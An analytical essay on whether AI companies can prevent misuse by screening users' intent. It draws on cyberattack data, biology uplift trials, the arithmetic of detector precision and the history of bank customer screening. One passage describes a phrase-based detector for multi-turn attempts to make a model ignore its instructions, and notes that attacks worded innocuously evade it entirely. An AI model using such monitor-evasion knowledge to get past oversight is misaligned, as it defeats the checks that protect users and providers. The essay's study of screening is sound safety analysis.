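# Can AI misuse be screened by intent once skill is no longer the barrier?

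## Why would AI companies try to screen users by intent?

Screening by intent means trying to prevent misuse of an AI system by judging who the user is and what they want the help for. A content filter, the more familiar safeguard, checks only the request and refuses it if the thing requested is harmful in itself. Companies that sell access to AI models have good reason to prefer content filters, which require nothing from the customer. But many requests read the same whoever sends them, so a content filter can't use them to distinguish users who intend harm from those who don't.

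The request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a programmer who wants to repair the code before anyone attacks it, or from a thief who has got hold of a company's code and wants a way into its systems. In February 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used this request to explain why it was starting an access programme for security work. OpenAI admits in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that defensive and harmful uses can be hard to tell apart, and that restrictions meant to prevent harm have got in the way of people working in good faith.

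A capability of this kind is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The programmer and the thief differ in their intent, which is what they mean to do with the help. Providers cannot observe intent and can only infer it from other signs.

### Intent, capability and opportunity

People who assess threats commonly hold that deliberate harm requires intent, ability and opportunity, which includes access to the target and to any materials. Because all three are required, their rates multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100,000 people in a country of 100 million wants to commit a particular atrocity, which is 1,000 people. If one in 500 of them has the necessary skill, only two are both willing and able, and lack of opportunity reduces the number further. If a machine then supplies the skill to one in ten of the 1,000, the two become 100, even though no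 more people want to commit the atrocity than before.

The need for scarce skill in this example is the skill barrier. Most people who might want to attempt a harmful project lack the knowledge and practice to succeed. Nobody designed this barrier as a security measure, but it worked as one because of how people acquire difficult skills. Training in virology takes years, and a person with a grievance would have to hold on to it throughout. The training leaves traces such as enrolments, supervisors and publications. It also takes place at universities and employers, which may notice a troubling student and which give most trainees a career to lose. Computer intrusion fits this description less well, since many hackers teach themselves. The barrier also never stopped trained people who decided to cause harm.

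If an AI model gives anyone with an account the skill to cause harm, lack of skill no longer holds back people who want to do so. The company behind the model has little control over their opportunity, since it doesn't guard the target's network or sell laboratory supplies. It can still screen by intent, withholding help from people who mean harm, if it can identify them.

That argument assumes that AI supplies the skill, and that lack of skill was what held attackers back. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) suggests testing such assumptions by asking whether a system can serve a given malicious use at all, how well it does so, and whether people use it that way in practice. It adds that the likelihood of misuse depends not only on the model but also on the skills, resources and intentions of the people involved, which are hard for outsiders to ascertain. There is now evidence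 that people use AI for cyberattacks in practice, while the public evidence on biology consists mostly of experiments on how well the models help.

### Cyberattacks

Unskilled people were attacking computers long before chatbots existed. The term "script kiddie", for someone who runs prewritten attack scripts without understanding them, dates to the 1990s. Language models made scam emails and malicious code easier to produce. In Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here*, a report on chatbots sold to criminals, Sergey Shykevich of the security company Check Point says, "You don't need to be a professional now." But Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos, quoted in the same report, thinks AI mostly widens the reach of familiar crimes.

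For a while the attack figures gave little support to either of them. On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. On 24 November, however, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

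The NCSC attributed the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which an AI model carries out the steps of an intrusion largely by itself. Developers made them for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points, so the frameworks are dual use. The NCSC found that, compared with human attackers who lack them, the frameworks work faster, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run at scale. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. But the agency found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploit, and it judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

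This finding only partly supports the premise that skill is no longer the barrier. AI saves labour for attackers who already knew how to break into a network, but it gives newcomers the ability to attack at all. The NCSC does not separate the two groups in its warning, but it says the tools give the typical attacker no new capability, which suggests that many of the attacks come from people who could have managed some of this before. The FBI has linked one of the frameworks, Artex, to both criminals and state-sponsored groups. In an earlier assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC forecast that AI tools would very probably enable more state and non-state actors to break into networks. The autumn's attacks are consistent with that forecast about newcomers but do not prove it.

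Japan has the most striking numbers. Companies there must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission, a government body, within three to five days of discovering them. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026, and then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives a total of 303 for September. The daily rate rose about fivefold between September and October, from roughly ten reports to 52. Between 1 April and 16 October the commission received 2,094 reports, compared with 1,256 in all of the previous fiscal year.

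*Double Trouble* says only that many of the breaches "are thought to" involve AI tools, and does not measure how much AI contributed to the rise. Reports can also outnumber attacks, because when an attacker breaks into a cloud service, each of its business customers may have a leak to report. An attack on 13 November against a single Japanese service, KARTE, led to breaches at about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). A fivefold rise in reports may therefore reflect a much smaller rise in attacks, and an even smaller rise in attackers. However, the commission's figures leave out financial and telecommunications firms, so they may understate the total number of breaches.

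One skill, language, does seem to have lost its value as a barrier. News On Japan's *AI Breaks Japan's Language Barrier, Fueling Rise in Cyberattacks* argues that Japanese companies used to be difficult targets for foreign hackers because so few hackers could write convincing Japanese. Wisniewski makes a similar observation about Spanish and Portuguese, where the wrong dialect used to expose scammers. Current models produce fluent, locally correct text for anyone who asks.

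### Biology

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. That result did not show whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments, and several groups set out to test this. They measure "uplift", which is how much better people do with an AI model than with other resources such as the web.

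*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the web and 76 to use the web alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The AI group used models that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, with their safety classifiers switched off. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

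So few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. However, participants with a model did better at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others. A pooled analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, but the interval includes no improvement. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

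Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, disagreed with the many readers who took the result as proof that the skill barrier in biology consists of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by doing the work. They went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task required participants to pick the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and join them. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right pieces and only 12 had ended up with the right product, which looks like a failure of manual skill. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces. The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

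Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the people who chose wrongly might have failed in the lab anyway. But choosing the pieces is work for a computer, and the models of mid-2025 often gave bad advice about it. Some of what the trial measured as a human skill barrier was therefore a weakness of those models. The 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

Skill is already no longer the barrier for tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using the web had also attempted four of the task sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better still when working alone, so the novices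 were getting less out of them than they could have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists 57 novices in this trial and models that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all from 2025.

Other results fall between the two trials. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. The institute also says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, which is in tension with the 5.2% that Hong and colleagues found. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* includes its own randomised trial, in which 527 teams played the attacker across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear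 tasks. Overall, the uplift stayed below the paper's threshold for concern, but it was slightly above the threshold for radiological tasks. Biology was the least worrying area.

The newest trial, from November 2026, compared novices who used a new model, Beam, to plan the reconstruction of a virus with novices who used an existing model, Kimi K3 (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). This comparison can help a developer judge whether releasing Beam would add to the existing risk, but it doesn't measure how far novices would get without AI. The sample was also too small for a statistically significant result.

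AI may also lower the skill barrier most for people who already have some training, in which case novices are the wrong people to watch. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that AI agents now carry out some biological design work by themselves, which lets more people use the design tools and lets experts test far more designs than before. A great many people have some training in biology, and nearly all of them are students, technicians and scientists doing ordinary work.

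### Materials, money and practice

Attackers have always needed more than skill, and in some fields skill was not even the main barrier. Scientific American describes Xanthorox, a chatbot for criminals, whose maker filmed it answering a request for instructions to build a nuclear weapon in a basement. It replied that the user would need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, information that has long been in college textbooks. Most people and many governments cannot get the material, and a more fluent explanation of what to do with it changes very little.

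Biology is less clear-cut. The participants in Active Site's trial were given a fully equipped and stocked laboratory. Unlike a real attacker, they did not have to pay for equipment, order supplies in their own names or hide what they were doing. The Beam report says its planning exercise also leaves out access to materials and equipment, laboratory skill, and whether the plans would work.

People disagree about how much protection a lack of laboratory practice offers. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so relying on inexperience is a poor security strategy. This is the expert judgement of scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose team has about 60 years of laboratory experience, but it is not backed by a trial. Some evidence from legitimate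 research points the other way. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports on a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which scientists used AI a great deal but benefited less in laboratory work than in other work. If AI gives professionals limited help with hands-on work, it probably gives amateurs limited help too, at least until robots do that work.

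Cyberattacks need no laboratory or rare material, the target is usually reachable online, and the NCSC describes the tools as cheap. Because opportunity is plentiful, attacks were limited more by shortages of skill and labour, and a rise in real attacks has appeared first in this field. The NCSC's remedy is to reduce the opportunity by fixing known weaknesses. That would work against attackers of every kind, including those no AI company could identify, but it depends on the diligence of thousands of potential victims, and an AI company can act only on its own users.

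### Why a filter on content is not enough

Content filters work when a request reveals its purpose. OpenAI trains its models to refuse explicit requests to steal someone's credentials, and runs automated classifiers that look for suspicious activity. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for help with theft, so refusing does little harm.

A filter that uses only the text of a request can't screen dual-use requests by intent, because it must treat identical texts the same way. Allowing "find vulnerabilities in my code" helps a thief as well as a programmer, while refusing it leaves the programmer's code unfixed. A stricter filter or a more intelligent classifier still couldn't tell the two users apart, because their intent isn't in the text.

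More text from a user can help reveal intent, up to a point. For example, the user might name a company and ask how to avoid being noticed by its staff. But a careful attacker will leave out such details, or split a large project into small requests that each look harmless. To connect these requests, the provider has to look at everything the account has done, which means judging the user rather than a single request.

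### What a provider can check instead

An AI company can inspect four things about a user: identity, credentials, stated purpose and behaviour. Here is what each amounts to for a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities.

| What the provider checks | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A real, named person or firm stands behind the account | Whether that person means harm |
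| Credentials | The person has a job or training that fits the request | Whether this request belongs to the job |
| Stated purpose | The user has put a reason on record | Whether the reason is true |
| Behaviour | The account acts as legitimate accounts usually do | Whether an ordinary pattern hides a harmful plan, or an odd one has an innocent cause |

The right-hand column lists ways each check can miss a user's intent. Each check gives evidence about intent, sometimes good evidence, but an honest tester and a dishonest one with the same employer, stated reason and working habits would both pass all four. Honest people can also fail the checks. A self-taught researcher who finds flaws in open-source software at weekends has no credential to show, and may work at odd hours on other people's code.

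Each check resembles one used in an older industry. Banks run a know-your-customer (KYC) check before giving a customer access to an account, verifying the customer's identity and often their occupation and purpose. A bank that finds a transaction suspicious must send the authorities a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR). Exporters of sensitive goods run an end-user check to find out who will actually hold an item and what it will be used for. AI companies borrow from both industries when they introduce tiered access, which reserves more capable or less restricted models for users who pass stricter checks, as in OpenAI's programme for security work.

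A behavioural signal is any feature of an account's activity, such as its timing, volume, payments or sequence of requests, that a provider treats as evidence about the user. Use-pattern monitoring means judging a user by many requests over time, or by links between accounts, instead of by single requests. Both require a provider who can watch this activity. Nobody can do so with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can run it.

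Since none of the checks reads intent directly, each of them will make mistakes, and four quantities describe how many and of what kind:

- The base rate is the share of all users who are malicious before any check is made.
- Recall is the share of malicious users that a check flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent users that a check flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged users who are in fact malicious.

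A company that advertises a screen will tend to quote its recall, the share of malicious users it catches. Precision, the share of flagged users who are actually malicious, matters more to someone whose account the company has just suspended. When malicious users are rare, precision can be very low even if the screen seldom errs.

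## How accurate would a screen have to be?

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how far precision falls as malicious users become rarer. Some of a screen's flags land on malicious users and some on innocent ones. The share of all users who are both malicious and flagged is the base rate, b, times recall, r. The share who are innocent and flagged is everyone else, 1 − b, times the false-positive rate, f. Precision is the malicious share divided by the two shares together:

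precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Put more simply, a flag multiplies the odds that a user is malicious by r / f. If a screen catches 90% of malicious users and flags 1% of innocent ones, a flag multiplies the odds by 90. Odds that start at one to 9,999 therefore rise only to about one to 111.

### The same detector at two base rates

*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) describes a detector for conversations in which a user tries, over several messages, to get an AI model to ignore its instructions. The detector scores each message against a list of suspicious phrases, starts from the highest score, and adds to it if many messages match or if the matches are of several kinds. Corll tested it on 10,654 conversations, of which 588 were attacks. It caught 534 of the attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and flagged 121 of the 10,066 other conversations, a false-positive rate of 1.20%. So 534 of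 its 655 flags were correct, a precision of 81.5%.

Corll takes this precision as a sign that the phrase list is specific enough for real use. But attacks made up 5.5% of the test set, and a real service would probably see far fewer. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is an attack. In a million conversations, the detector would catch 91 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 12,000 of the 999,900 innocent conversations. Its precision would be about 0.75%, or one correct flag in 133, even though its error rates are the same as in the test.

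Better recall would hardly help, because precision would still be only 0.8% if the detector caught all 100 attacks. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 innocent conversations. That is about 130 times lower than the rate Corll measured.

Real users also have more than one conversation. If false alarms occurred at random, an innocent person with 50 conversations would have a 45% chance of at least one flag. In practice, false alarms repeatedly affect the same people, so most users would have none and a few would have many. The examples below assume one conversation per user.

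The recall figure is probably too high as well. Corll assembled nearly all of the attacks from phrases in a public collection of adversarial prompts. The detector caught none of the attacks in two other collections, where the attackers used innocuous language throughout. Corll left these collections out of the results because phrase matching cannot detect such attacks, but careful attackers are likely to use innocuous language too.

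A commercial product has the same difficulty. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and other harms on platforms with young users. On English text, it caught between 84.9% and 94.1% of harmful cases, depending on the category, and flagged between 0% and 4.3% of harmless ones. If 1% of messages were harmful, only 18% to 36% of flags would be correct in the three categories where the service raised false alarms. It raised none in the other three, but each of those had fewer than 120 harmless English cases, so the true false-positive rate could be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, about one flag in five would be correct.

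Language models wrote all of Tuzhykov's test cases. Most of the harmless ones were written to resemble harmful ones, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms. But a base rate of 1% is high. If one message in 10,000 were harmful, only about one flag in 180 would be correct, even in the most precise of the three categories that had false alarms. A firm engaged by the vendor paid for the study.

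A false-positive rate is also an average over very different people. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that watch AI agents for signs that an attacker has taken control of them. It reports that one detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. Among an AI company's customers, the hard cases are people such as security testers and virologists, whose risk of a false flag is much higher than the average.

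### Adding a second check

A provider could check flagged users again and act only if both checks flag them. Suppose the second check has the same recall and false-positive rate as the first, and their errors are independent. About 145 of the 12,000 innocent users would still be flagged, along with 82 of the 91 malicious ones, which would raise precision to about 36%. However, the provider would miss 18 of the original 100 malicious users, up from nine.

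Independence here means that an innocent user flagged by one check is no more likely than anyone else to be flagged by the other. This is rarely true, because both checks flag people in the same innocent professions. Corll's false alarms came from role-play, discussions of what AI systems can do, and fiction with authority figures in it. A different detector sensitive to the same subjects will flag the same novelists and AI researchers. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems, use similar vocabulary and tools to intruders, and often work similar hours.

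Precision therefore depends on how often the second check flags innocent people whom the first has already flagged. If it flags a tenth of them, precision is about 6%, and if it flags half, precision is 1.4%. This overlap is greatest when the same check is run twice. Tuzhykov put all 2,332 test cases through the commercial service three times, and only 74 ever received a different decision.

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) note in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* that developers often pair a low-compute monitor, which reads a model's internal activity, with a second, more accurate model that reads the text. Their own low-compute monitor caught 93.1% of harmful passages when set to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. At that setting, the second model would have a great many false alarms to clear.

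Yet different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this tendency is stronger among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so replacing both checks with better models may make their errors less independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of automated judge erred in the same places on grading tasks, so combining them gained little. Neither paper studied misuse, but there is no evident reason screening would be an exception.

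Errors are more likely to be independent if the checks use different kinds of evidence, such as a verified employer and the content of requests. Even then, self-taught security researchers with no employer to verify may fail both.

### Checking a smaller group

A provider can also raise the base rate by checking fewer people. Suppose it introduces tiered access for a risky capability, and 20 of the 20,000 applicants are malicious. The base rate is then one in 1,000, ten times higher than before, because people who want a dangerous capability for bad reasons are more likely to apply than the average user. If Corll's detector worked equally well on applicants, it would flag 18 of the malicious ones and about 240 of the innocent ones, a precision of 7%.

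| Situation | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corll's test set | 534 | 121 | 81.5% |
| One check on a million users, one in 10,000 malicious | 91 | 12,000 | 0.75% |
| Two checks on the same million, independent errors | 82 | 145 | 36% |
| Two checks, the second flagging a tenth of the innocent users already flagged | 82 | 1,200 | 6% |
| Two checks, the second flagging half of them | 82 | 6,000 | 1.4% |
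| One check on 20,000 applicants, 20 of them malicious | 18 | 240 | 7% |

At seven per cent precision, 13 in every 14 flagged applicants are still innocent. But staff can interview 258 people for every million users, whereas they couldn't interview 12,000. Screening only applicants also spares everyone else. If the application form deterred most malicious applicants, precision would fall because fewer would be left to catch, but the service would be safer. Precision measures how far to trust a flag, not how much harm the form and the screen prevent together.

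### When is a flag enough to act on?

Whether a precision of 7% is too low depends on what the provider does to the people it flags. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is malicious, C the cost of restricting an innocent user, and L the loss that the provider avoids by restricting a malicious one. Restricting the user has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and leaving the user alone has an expected cost of p × L. It is therefore worth restricting the user when

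p > C / (C + L)

Suppose, with invented amounts, that a malicious user would commit fraud worth $10,000 and that a wrongful suspension costs an innocent user $1,000. The threshold for suspension is then 1,000 / 11,000, or about 9%. A single flag (0.75%) and a flag in the group of applicants (7%) are both below the threshold, while two independent flags (36%) are above it.

The threshold is lower when the response costs an innocent user less. Asking what the user is working on might take a dollar's worth of time. Fraudsters can lie in their answers, so suppose that asking stops only one fraud in ten. The threshold is then 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%, and the provider should ask everyone it flags. A report to the police might cost an innocent person $50,000 in legal fees and lost work, which raises the threshold to 83%. None of the screens described above reaches that on a realistic base rate.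 Banks work to a far lower standard, since they must file suspicious activity reports on mere suspicion.

Catastrophic harm lowers the threshold for suspension. Suppose each malicious user has one chance in 1,000 of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million. The threshold then falls to 0.01%, and a single flag is more than enough to justify suspension. Suspending every flagged user among the million would cost innocent users about $12 million and avoid an expected loss of about $900 million.

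If the expected loss per malicious user is $1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.0001%. Even a user the detector has not flagged has about a 0.0009% chance of being malicious, so a provider following the rule would refuse everyone, which withdraws the capability rather than screening users by intent.

The rule depends on L, which is a guess for harms that have never happened. A large enough guess can justify any restriction. L also covers only the loss that the restriction prevents, so it is smaller if a refused user can get the same help elsewhere. The company choosing the threshold bears little of C. When it wrongly suspends a user, it loses a subscription, but the user may lose work or reputation.

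### The dispute over predicting terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies considered searching everyday records, such as purchases, travel and phone calls, for patterns that would reveal terrorists. Jeff Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Jim Harper, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this could not work.

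Jonas and Harper observed that companies predict behaviour by learning from examples. Marketers have millions of purchases to learn from, and card companies have thousands of known frauds a year. Terrorist attacks are few and differ from one another, so there is no pattern to learn. Even a search that was 99% accurate would produce about three million suspects among nearly 300 million Americans. They also argued that marketers tolerate being wrong more than 90% of the time because an unwanted leaflet costs them perhaps a dollar. An investigation is more like a biopsy, which nobody would perform on three million healthy people to confirm a screening test.

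Jonas and Harper's main example is a search that Hank Asher, the owner of an information company called Seisint, ran shortly after the September 11 attacks. Asher looked for people with characteristics that might suggest ties to terrorism, including religion and ethnicity, and produced a list of 1,200, five of whom were hijackers. Jonas and Harper count this as a failure because more than 99% of the list was wrong even with the benefit of hindsight. However, five in 1,200 is tens of thousands of times the rate in the general population. The list might have helped an analyst choose which files to read, though arresting everyone on it would have been a disaster. Hindsight remains a serious problem, because Asher knew what kind of attacker to look for.

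Jonas and Harper preferred to start from known suspects and follow their connections. The CIA had linked two of the September 11 hijackers to al-Qaeda well before the attacks. Both men were living in the United States under their own names, and they shared addresses and a payment card with others in the plot.

Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security, replied in testimony to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007). Taipale accepts that a single search of everyone would flag mostly innocent people. With 3,000 terrorists in a population of 300 million, a classifier that was right 99.9% of the time would flag about 100 innocent people for every terrorist. But Taipale argues that real systems start with a group already at higher risk, apply several checks in turn, and collect more intrusive data only on those who remain. They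 can then follow links from confirmed suspects to find people whom earlier checks missed. Attacks may be rare, but the activities that precede them, such as identity theft and weapons purchases, are common enough to have patterns. Taipale adds that a flag should lead only to further inquiry, never to a penalty.

Harper (2007) criticizes Taipale's case in *Written Questions for Jim Harper*. Starting with a high-risk group assumes that investigators already know where the terrorists are, which is what the search was supposed to find out. People flagged by the initial check lose privacy as soon as someone collects more data on them, even if a later check clears them. And if the method needs link-following to work, the link-following is probably what produces the results. Taipale's case also depends on the models being independent. In an interview in GCN's *Privacy, efficiency on the agenda*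 (2007), Taipale credits "multiple, independent models" with removing false positives quickly, but models that share their errors would be much less effective at this.

Later assessments are similarly divided. The Cato Institute quotes a report in which JASON, a group that advises the US Defense Department, says that nobody can validate a model of rare events that have not yet occurred. Chatham House (2019), a British policy institute, suggests that predictive methods could reduce the number of people under invasive monitoring if the methods direct attention accurately.

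An AI company is better placed than the agencies were in at least two respects. First, when people apply for a risky capability, they identify themselves, so the company needn't know in advance who is in the high-risk group. That makes Harper's complaint about the group much weaker. Second, the company can learn from many past cases of fraud and computer intrusion, though the objection about missing patterns still applies in full to mass-casualty biology, where there are almost no past cases.

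### The few who would cause mass harm

High recall is reassuring when each missed user does limited damage, but it may not be enough for the people whom the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual" in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). They would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves, whether from ideology, revenge, delusion or curiosity, and punishment does not deter them. Bostrom thinks it plausible, though he has no measurement, that they make up more than one person in a million.

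On a service with 100 million users, one in a million is 100 people. A screen with Corll's recall would miss nine of them, which is far too many if any one of them could kill millions. A screen would need a recall of 99.3% to have even odds of stopping all 100, assuming it catches or misses each person independently. A screen with Corll's recall and false-positive rate would also flag 1.2 million innocent users, or about 13,000 for each of the 91 people it caught.

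Bostrom also argues that shrinking the residual reduces the danger less than one might expect, because nobody knows how many such people it would take for some future technology to devastate civilisation. It might take one or hundreds. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the residual helps only in the few cases where the whole group would have been enough but half of it would not. Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk by 5% to 10%. By the same reasoning, a screen that stopped 90.8% of the residual would cut the risk by roughly 17% to 35%, and only if the people it stopped could not get the same help elsewhere.

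Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who replied to Bostrom, proposes reducing the residual through deradicalisation, but the same arithmetic applies. Bostrom's own solution is policing thorough enough for states to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. In the paper, he says almost nothing about the downsides, which he leaves to a fuller evaluation.

Bostrom does think screening could help early on. When a dangerous technology is new, it may be hard to use and need special equipment, so only a small group of experts could misuse it. Closer checks on people applying to work in the relevant laboratories could then lower the risk appreciably for a few years, while people build other defences. This works only while the skill barrier holds, and an AI model that supplies the skill shortens that period.

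### Preventing misuse and preserving use

Every setting of a screen blocks some legitimate use to prevent some misuse. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and warn that restricting a capability can reduce legitimate use more than misuse. Their example of a clumsy restriction is that DALL-E 2, an early image generator, would not draw Joe Biden announcing a campaign in a funny hat.

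They consider restrictions warranted when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient, and there is a way to target the restriction. In the arithmetic, high potential harm makes L large. If another measure would have prevented the harm anyway, L is small, because the restriction avoids little. Targeting means a low false-positive rate or a small group to check. Some measures avoid judging AI users at all. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), the later journal version, mentions efforts to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening leaves people free to use a model for anything that doesn't require the material.

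As a screen becomes stricter, it blocks more innocent conversations for each additional attack it catches. Corll tested a range of settings, and a more sensitive one raised recall from 90.8% to 95.9% and the false-positive rate from 1.20% to 1.51%. If one in 10,000 conversations is an attack, that change would catch about five more attacks per million conversations and block about 3,100 more innocent ones, or about 600 for each additional attack caught. If each wrongful block costs $1,000, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if each additional attack it stops would have done more than about $600,000 of damage.

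## What has customer screening achieved against financial crime?

Banks have had to judge their customers for decades, and have a longer record than any other industry of trying to identify those with criminal aims. The crime they look for is money laundering, which *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) defines as an illicit transfer of money. This definition covers both criminals who move the proceeds of a crime until the money looks legitimate and people who finance terrorism by moving money, most of it legally earned, to pay for a future attack.

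In the United States, the main law is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. More than 180 countries have committed to similar standards set by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body founded by rich countries.

### How a bank screens a customer

When someone opens an account for a small import company, the bank asks for a passport or similar document to verify who they are. It also asks who really owns the company, because an account in the company's name can hide the person behind it. It then compares the names it has collected with sanctions lists, which name people and organisations it must not do business with. These checks establish who the customer is, but unless a name is on a list, they reveal nothing about what the customer plans to do.

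The bank starts guessing at a customer's purpose when it assigns a risk rating, based on factors such as the customer's country and line of business. Under what FATF calls the risk-based approach, riskier customers should get more scrutiny. Once the account is open, software monitors the transactions and raises an alert when they fit a suspicious pattern or don't fit the business the customer described. If an employee looks into the alert and finds no innocent explanation, the bank files a SAR with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. A SAR reports a suspicion, not a finding of guilt, and the bank may never learn whether the suspicion was right.

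US banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000, even if nothing about them seems suspicious. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but criminals can stay under it by splitting a large sum into smaller deposits, which is called structuring or smurfing. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* explains that banks therefore add up all the cash a customer moves in a business day, even at different branches.

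According to Takáts, the US government introduced the suspicious activity report (SAR) in 1996 because fixed rules were weak. The government deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not be sure of avoiding a report by following a known rule. Splitting a large sum into a run of deposits just below $10,000 then became suspicious in itself, although a busy restaurant can produce the same pattern honestly.

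### What happens to the reports

US financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) and 21.5 million cash reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They had filed 4.3 million SARs in 2022. Investigators and other officials searched the database that holds these reports 63.9 million times in fiscal year 2025.

The best-known evidence on how often law enforcement follows up on suspicious activity reports (SARs) comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks. The 19 banks in the study reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of SARs. At that rate, the 19 banks together would have had about 25,600 follow-ups, or one for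 every 625 alerts.

The 4% does not measure the share of SARs that correctly identify crime, because an investigator can use a report from the database without contacting the bank, and a report can be right about a crime that nobody has time to pursue. The banks also have an interest in showing that their work is wasted. But their figures for risk ratings also suggest a low yield. They had rated about 2.36 million customers as high risk, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3% of them.

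Checks against sanctions lists found even less. The banks reported a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million. The low rate is only weak evidence that the checks are useless, because people on a public list have good reason not to apply in their own names.

Federal investigators' own figures show much heavier use of the reports. In 2025, criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, searched the database in 94% of their cases. In 88.6% of the investigations they opened, the main subject had at least one report on file. But only 11.7% of their investigations started from a report. The reports helped far more often with people investigators already suspected for other reasons than with finding new suspects.

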